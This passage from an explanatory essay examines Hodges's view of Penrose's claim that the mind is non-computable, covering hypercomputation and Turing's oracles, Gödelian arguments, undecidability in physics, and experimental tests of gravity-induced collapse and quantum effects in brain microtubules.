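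Hodges leaves nearly all of this out of the *Science* essay. He calls Penrose's ideas perhaps the best known of those that go beyond the computable, says they grew from the same question about mind and brain that had motivated Turing, and explains what they would require of physics. He never says they are true, though a reader who knows that he studied under Penrose may take the friendly tone for agreement.

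### Machines with infinite resources

Before discussing Penrose, Hodges mentions thought experiments that get past Turing's limits "rather trivially" by allowing machine parts to work at unlimited speed or measurements to have unlimited accuracy. Researchers use the term hypercomputation for any scheme that would do in a finite time what no Turing machine can do.

The boundless-speed machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, it finishes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether some Turing machine ever halts, it simulates that machine and switches on a lamp if the simulation halts. If the lamp is still off after two seconds, the Turing machine never halts. The obstacle is physical, because before the 150th step the steps would already have to be shorter than 10⁻⁴³ seconds,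 a scale at which many physicists expect ordinary ideas of time to break down. In the 2007 paper Hodges adds that such a device could finish any computation in as short a time as its owner liked. He thinks that calling it merely "accelerated" hides how different a world it would need.

The other kind of machine gets its answers by measuring a physical quantity. Consider a number whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th Turing machine halts and 0 if it does not. This number is uncomputable, and if some length or voltage had exactly that value, measuring it would solve the halting problem. Hodges objects that every real measurement has a margin of error, and any margin, however narrow, contains computable numbers. For example, a reading of 0.7316, give or take 0.0001, is consistent with exactly 0.7316, which a simple Turing machine can print. No finite measurement can therefore distinguish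 an uncomputable quantity from a computable one.

That argument also requires a limit on the precision of measurement, because a supporter could otherwise propose measuring forever, gaining a few more digits each time. Hodges takes this limit from physics. Matter consists of atoms, and gravitational waves from a distant galaxy would be enough to wipe out all but the first few decimal places. The measurements therefore yield a finite list of digits, which a Turing machine can have in its table.

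Hodges also rejects the suggestion that randomness would help. An endless string of random digits is almost certain to be uncomputable, but he argues that the digits don't mean anything, so nobody can use them to answer a question. He has more respect for Warren Smith's models, in which the equations of classical physics produce uncomputable behaviour, but these models need infinite precision and ignore the fact that matter is made of atoms.

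### Oracles and the dispute with Copeland

Turing's 1938 thesis describes something that looks like a hypercomputer, with an "oracle" that answers an uncomputable question on demand, such as whether a given machine halts. A machine connected to the oracle writes a question on its tape and enters a special state. The oracle then puts the machine into one of two other states, for yes or no, and the machine continues by its ordinary rules. Turing used the idea to compare unsolvable problems. The diagonal argument of 1936 still applies, so no machine with a given oracle can decide which machines with that oracle halt.

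Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot brought oracles to a wide public in Scientific American's *Alan Turing's Forgotten Ideas in Computer Science* (1999), which presented Turing as having anticipated hypercomputation. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland argues that Turing's 1936 thesis is about what a person can work out by following rules with pencil and paper, and sets no limit on machines in general. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, he points out that Turing did not explain how to build an oracle, but in 1936 he had not explained how to build a universal machine either. Turing once said that a universal machine would have to be as big as the Albert Hall, and electronics later made it practical. Copeland thinks that oracles might have a similar history, and that the brain might turn out to contain one. Copeland and Proudfoot make more modest claims in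 *Introduction to Hypercomputation* (2000), where they call the prospect of building such machines "a big if" and allow that the project "may simply fizzle out".

In *Machines and Oracles*, Hodges criticized the magazine article for illustrating an oracle with an electrical capacitor whose exact charge was an uncomputable number. He called this "the most ludicrous proposal ever aired in *Scientific American*" and wrote that asking for such a charge is like asking for the exact width of a cloud.

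Hodges's historical reply is stronger than his mockery. Turing wrote that he would go no further into the nature of the oracle "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". Copeland cites only the first half of that sentence when he introduces oracles in his paper on the brain. Turing did call the whole arrangement a new kind of machine, as Copeland and Proudfoot say, but he said that the oracle, the part that does the uncomputable work, was not a machine. He also left oracles out of his long classification of machines in 1948. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges objects to putting an oracle on a par with basic operations such as reading a symbol, because an oracle is infinitely more powerful than any modern computer.

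Hodges's argument about 1936 is weaker. He relies on Alonzo Church, who supervised Turing's thesis and reviewed the 1936 paper in 1937. Church explained a computable sequence as one that a machine "occupying a finite space and with working parts of finite size" could write down, and he treated a human calculator as a special case. Turing is not known to have objected. But in the 2007 paper Hodges calls the review "curiously inaccurate", because Turing had analysed a person following rules and had said nothing about the size of machines. Copeland is therefore right that the 1936 paper does not show that every possible machine is limited in the same way. The documents support Hodges on whether Turing ever proposed building an oracle.

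Hodges and Copeland agree on more than the tone of their quarrel suggests. In a 2002 talk in Lausanne, Hodges said he agreed with Copeland "in a very general sense" that nobody should assume the physical world is computable without investigating it. He also credited Copeland with publishing Turing's 1951 talk and noticing its sentence about Eddington, which Hodges had underrated in his biography. But they interpret that sentence differently. Copeland links unpredictability with random elements and oracles, while Hodges links it with the unsolved problem of reduction. Turing's letter to Worsley is awkward for both of them, because in it he treats chance in the brain as something a computer can simply sample.

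Penrose's theory only partly belongs in this dispute. Hodges notes that Penrose isn't proposing to build anything, and an oracle would not satisfy Penrose. If mathematicians trusted the methods of some oracle machine, the argument from Gödel would give them a truth that the machine could not establish. Copeland points out that the same thing happens with each more powerful oracle, and thinks this comes close to reducing the argument to absurdity. Penrose (2016), in *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind*, tried a "cautious oracle", which may answer correctly, admit that it has no answer, or go on trying forever. It fails in the same way. Penrose takes this as a sign that the missing physics must be very subtle. It seems more likely that something is wrong with the argument, because if it rules out every mechanism anyone can define, computable or not, it gives no particular reason to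 single out computation.

### Does this belong to Turing's legacy?

Hodges admits that any theory like Penrose's contradicts what Turing said after 1945, but he calls the contradiction superficial. At a deeper level, he writes, "anything that brings together the fundamentals of logical and physical description" is part of Turing's legacy.

This is largely a fair description of how Turing worked. In his 1948 report, he pointed out that the speed of light limits how fast a computer can run, and estimated how long random thermal motion would take to make an error virtually certain (10 to the power of 10¹⁷ years). He came to logic with a background in physics and was working on quantum mechanics again when he died. He also asked whether quantum indeterminacy affects what a machine can imitate, which few logicians of his time would have thought to do.

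But counting anything that joins logic to physics as part of Turing's legacy is too generous. Copeland's capacitor would then belong to it too, and Hodges was appalled to see Turing's name attached to that. Hodges could fairly answer that Copeland credited Turing with a proposal Turing never made, whereas he credits Turing only with a question. That claim is more modest, and the evidence supports it. Penrose's theory still contradicts Turing's view substantially, because from 1945 Turing argued that a computer could do whatever the brain does in thinking, and the theory requires that to be false.

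## Where the two views part, and the evidence

Penrose is right about the brain only if mathematical understanding exceeds what any algorithm can do, some law of physics is uncomputable, and the brain uses that law. He infers the claims about physics and the brain from the claim about understanding, but logicians, physicists and biologists have examined each claim separately.

### Does mathematical understanding exceed every algorithm?

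The main logical objection to Penrose is that Gödel's theorem gives mathematicians only a conditional truth. Let F be a formal system, G its Gödel sentence, and Con(F) the statement that F never contradicts itself. F itself can prove

Con(F) → G

so a mathematician studying F and a computer running F both know that G is true if F is consistent. The mathematician gets ahead only by also knowing Con(F). F cannot prove Con(F), because that would immediately give it a proof of G.

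Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But a system F that described everything a mathematician could ever establish would be enormous, and nobody has any way to tell that it is consistent. A mathematician whose reasoning followed F could prove that G is true if F is consistent, but could not prove G itself, just like the computer. Good logicians have misjudged much smaller systems. Church published one in 1932 that was found to be inconsistent three years later (Kirkpatrick, 2026, *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*).

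The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem against mechanism before Penrose did. Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas said that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency, since an inconsistent system would prove that 2 and 2 make 5. But a machine can be consistent without anyone being able to vouch for it, and the human mind might be such a machine.

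Penrose allows for this possibility by concluding only that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound procedure. He then argues, according to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), that their procedures "ought all to be knowable", because mathematicians are doing what they think they are doing and not blindly following an unfathomable algorithm. Here Penrose confuses reasons with mechanisms. A mathematician can explain every step of a proof without knowing what in the brain makes the steps convincing, much as people can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to write down the grammar of their language.

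In 1994 Penrose added a subtler argument, in which a mathematician supposes "I am F" and derives a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers answered that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty of being sound, and would arise whether or not the mathematician was a machine. The survey *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) calls Penrose's 1994 argument the most promising version of the case against mechanism. It also reports that most philosophers and logicians find neither Lucas nor Penrose fully convincing, though they disagree about where the arguments go wrong. That disagreement does little to help Penrose, because an argument with several doubtful steps can fail at any of them.

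Nobody has anything close to a complete description of a mathematician's reasoning as an algorithm. Such a description would do much to settle the matter, because the mathematician could then try to establish the algorithm's Gödel sentence.

Computers have solved open problems in mathematics. The Robbins conjecture is that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it since the 1930s when William McCune's program EQP found a proof in 1996, after searching for about eight days. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of its kind, which came from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49.

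Computation can therefore produce research mathematics. Kirkpatrick suggests that electronic computers "may not be able to achieve the same logical sophistication as logicians". That looks wrong as a forecast of which theorems computers can prove.

Such results do not test Penrose's claim, however. A proof that a checker accepts is a finite string of symbols, built from fixed axioms by fixed rules, so a program that listed all such strings in order of length would eventually reach it. Penrose could therefore agree that an algorithm can find every theorem that has a computer-checked proof. His claim is about statements that a given system cannot prove, such as the Gödel sentence of the proof checker's own system. A computer can prove that sentence too if someone gives it a stronger axiom, and the dispute is about how a human or machine becomes justified in accepting that axiom.

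### Are the laws of physics computable?

According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, no physical system can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and concluded that even it could not compute any function that a Turing machine cannot.

A quantum computer stores its data in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of two states. The state of *n* qubits is described by a list of 2*ⁿ* numbers called amplitudes. Each operation multiplies the list by a known matrix, and the squared size of each amplitude at the end gives the probability of one possible reading. A Turing machine can do all this arithmetic to any accuracy. Ten qubits need 1,024 amplitudes, but 300 need more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the simulation soon becomes too slow to be practical. Turing's definition of the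 computable sets no limit on time or tape, so the only advantage a quantum computer can have over a Turing machine is speed.

The physicist Tien Kieu claimed in 2001 that a different quantum procedure could solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No Turing machine can do this for every equation. Kieu proposed a system whose possible energies were the squares of the polynomial's values at all whole numbers. If an experimenter changed a simple system into this one slowly enough, it would settle into its lowest energy, and measuring that energy would show whether the polynomial ever equals zero.

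In *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?*, Hodges reports that the mathematician Warren Smith had found counterexamples to the result Kieu needed. Hodges argues that the scheme would fail even if someone repaired the mathematics, because it needs infinite precision. His example is the equation 2*M*² − *N*² = 0, which has no solution in positive whole numbers because √2 is irrational. The apparatus has to represent the coefficient 2 exactly. If it represented 2 as about 2.0000000000045, the left-hand side would come out as zero at *M* = 470,832 and *N* = 665,857, where its true value is −1. The search has no upper limit on *M* and *N*, so even a much smaller error would eventually spoil the result. Ordinary quantum computing, by contrast, tolerates small errors, and engineers put much of their effort into controlling them.

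Hodges also rejects Kieu's suggestion that quantum randomness provides the extra power. Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved in 1956 that a machine with a random element can compute nothing that a machine without one can't, if the probabilities are computable. If a probability is an uncomputable number, the machine can extract it, but only because somebody has already built it in.

More generally, Hodges points out that models in physics normally remain useful despite small corrections. The simple quantum theory of the hydrogen atom is still used even though relativity changes its results slightly, whereas Kieu's model is useless unless it is exactly right.

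Undecidable questions do occur in physics, as Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved. The spectral gap of a material is the energy difference between its lowest state and the next one up. The researchers considered square grids of particles in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere, and asked whether a gap remains as the grid grows without limit. They built a family of such grids, one for each whole number *n*, in this way:

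1. They wrote the digits of *n* into one of the numbers that set the strength of the interactions.
2. They designed the interactions so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of a whole computation, in which a universal machine reads *n* and runs on it.
3. They used a pattern of tiles that never repeats to mark out squares of ever larger sizes, with a copy of the computation along one edge of each. Larger squares give the machine more tape and time.
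4. They added an energy penalty for halting. If the machine halts on *n*, all the squares above some size incur the penalty and a gap of at least 1 opens, in units set by the strongest interaction. If it never halts, there is no gap.

A general method for finding gaps would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

Nobody can use this result to make a material serve as an oracle. Real samples are finite, and a computer can in principle work out the energies of any finite grid. A growing grid may look gapless until a gap suddenly appears at some threshold size, and no program can calculate that size in every case. An experimenter whose sample shows no gap does not know whether a larger one would, just as someone watching a program run does not know whether it will halt later. The interactions would also have to be exact, because an arbitrarily small change in them can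 open or close the gap.

Cubitt and colleagues called their models highly artificial and did not know whether the undecidability survives small deviations from them. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result from grids to chains of particles, but *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidability is unstable in chains.

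Some physicists have drawn much larger conclusions from undecidability. *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025) treats a future theory of quantum gravity as a set of axioms and applies Gödel's theorem to it. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), by Faizal and colleagues, goes further, arguing that if calculations from axioms generate spacetime, some facts about the universe must be beyond all calculation. It concludes that only "non-algorithmic understanding" could reach those facts and that the universe could not be a simulation.

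Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that incompleteness limits what people can prove about a system, not what the system can do. He compares the universe to Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off by a simple rule. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether all the cells will eventually turn off, yet any laptop can run the game step by step. Redden is right, because simulating a universe would only require following its laws, not proving every truth about them.

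Measurements alone could never settle whether physics is computable, since some computable law fits any finite list of results. Evidence for uncomputable physics would have to come from a theory with uncomputable laws that made new predictions and did better than its computable rivals. No such theory exists. Hodges notes that too little is known about Penrose's proposed law to ask how much precision it would need. The objection to Kieu therefore cannot yet be applied to it.

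### Does the brain use the physics that Penrose needs?

Penrose's view depends on gravity causing wave-function reduction, also called collapse. The most direct test would be to put a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms in two places at once and time how long it stayed that way. By his formula, it should settle into one place within 2 to 13 thousandths of a second. By 2021, experimenters had done this only with molecules tens of billions of times lighter.

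Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked instead for radiation, a possible side effect of collapse. The physicist Lajos Diósi had independently proposed a similar formula for the collapse time, along with equations for how collapse happens. In his equations, collapse is random and gives particles tiny kicks, which make charged particles give off radiation. The amount of radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, where R₀ is the length over which the mass of each nucleus is spread out. If the mass were at a single point, collapse would be instantaneous. Penrose's approach determines R₀ from the quantum spread of the nucleus's position, without any adjustable number.

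The researchers ran a germanium detector for about 62 days in the Gran Sasso laboratory, deep under a mountain in Italy. They counted 576 events in the energy range they analysed, against 506 expected from known sources, and concluded with 95% probability that R₀ is greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, roughly the radius of a hydrogen atom. Penrose's approach gives about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for germanium. By the researchers' formula, that value should have produced about 140,000 additional events.

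In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) write that the experiment excluded one version of the theory, which combines Diósi's equations with Penrose's value for R₀. Their group includes Diósi and other members of the original team. Penrose's formula for the collapse time predicts no radiation by itself, so the experiment did not test it. Diósi's equations also remain possible with a larger R₀, though a later search for X-rays, in a detector built to find dark matter, raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres (*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, 2025).

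The experiment is even weaker evidence against an uncomputable law. Donadi and colleagues assumed that collapses occur at random, like radioactive decays. Penrose has not given equations for his uncomputable alternative, so there is no specific prediction to test.

Even if gravity does cause collapse, a quantum state in the brain would have to last long enough for gravity to act on it. Surrounding particles usually destroy such states first, a process called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly this would happen. When a nerve cell fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a cell that was both firing and not firing would have about a million ions on both sides at once. A single collision with any of them would destroy this state. For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance travelling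 along the tube that was in two places at once.

| Quantum state | Source of decoherence | Estimated lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell firing and not firing | Collisions with ions or water molecules | 10⁻²⁰ seconds |
| Nerve cell firing and not firing | Electric force of nearby ions | 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |
| Microtubule disturbance in two places | Electric force of the nearest ion | 10⁻¹³ seconds |

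Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so the microtubule state would vanish at least a hundred billion times too soon.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had tested a different theory. Tegmark assumed that the two positions were tens of nanometres apart, but in Orch-OR the separation is about the width of an atomic nucleus, ten million times less. With this and other changes, they calculated lifetimes of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Their objection about distance is fair, but *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake in how they treated temperature, so their longer lifetimes are also uncertain.

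The theory has also changed since Tegmark wrote. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Penrose and Hameroff at first supposed that a conscious moment took 25 thousandths of a second and involved 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the protein units of microtubules. In 2014 they shortened this to 10⁻⁷ seconds. A shorter time is easier to achieve, but by Penrose's formula it requires more mass, so the quantum state now has to include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, some 50,000 times as many as before.

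Experiments on anaesthetics examine whether microtubules have anything to do with consciousness. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight male rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and measured how long each rat breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane before it could no longer turn over when placed on its back. The people measuring did not know which rats had received the drug. After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight took longer.

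The weakness is that every drug session came after the control sessions, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most about 40 seconds. But in four rats that never had the drug, the time also rose, by 69 seconds, between the early and late sessions. That rise took about 70 days, and the drug phase lasted no more than 22, so tolerance probably does not explain everything. A group of undrugged rats on the same schedule would have shown how much it explains.

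Mouse experiments make it more likely that the effect is real. Li, You and Martyn (2025) gave mice morphine or one of three drugs that act on microtubules for more than two weeks, then exposed them to increasing concentrations of isoflurane. Ma and Wang think the results broadly replicate the rat study, but they still want larger experiments in independent laboratories, with the hypotheses registered in advance.

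Even a firm result would show only that microtubules affect anaesthesia. Cells use microtubules to transport materials, so a drug that changes them could alter how nerve cells signal without any quantum effects. Khan and colleagues accept that their finding may be consistent with non-quantum theories. Isoflurane also acts on other parts of the cell. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* describes mice bred with a version of one calcium channel that isoflurane does not activate, and attributes part of the drug's effect to that channel.

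More direct evidence of quantum effects comes from microtubules in solution. When light excites one part of a microtubule, the energy moves to neighbouring parts. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports an experiment in which the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres on average, but only 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another, etomidate. Ma and Wang think quantum mechanics explains this movement more naturally than simple hopping does. But 6.6 nanometres is only about a quarter of the width of one microtubule, and Orch-OR needs a single quantum state spread over many nerve cells.

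To support Penrose's account of the brain, experimenters would have to find such a state in a living animal, show that it disappears under anaesthesia, and show that gravity ends it at the time his formula gives. They would also have to show that its outcomes differ from the probabilities of standard quantum theory in a way that matters for thought. Without that result, a computer making random choices could still imitate the brain, as Turing said.
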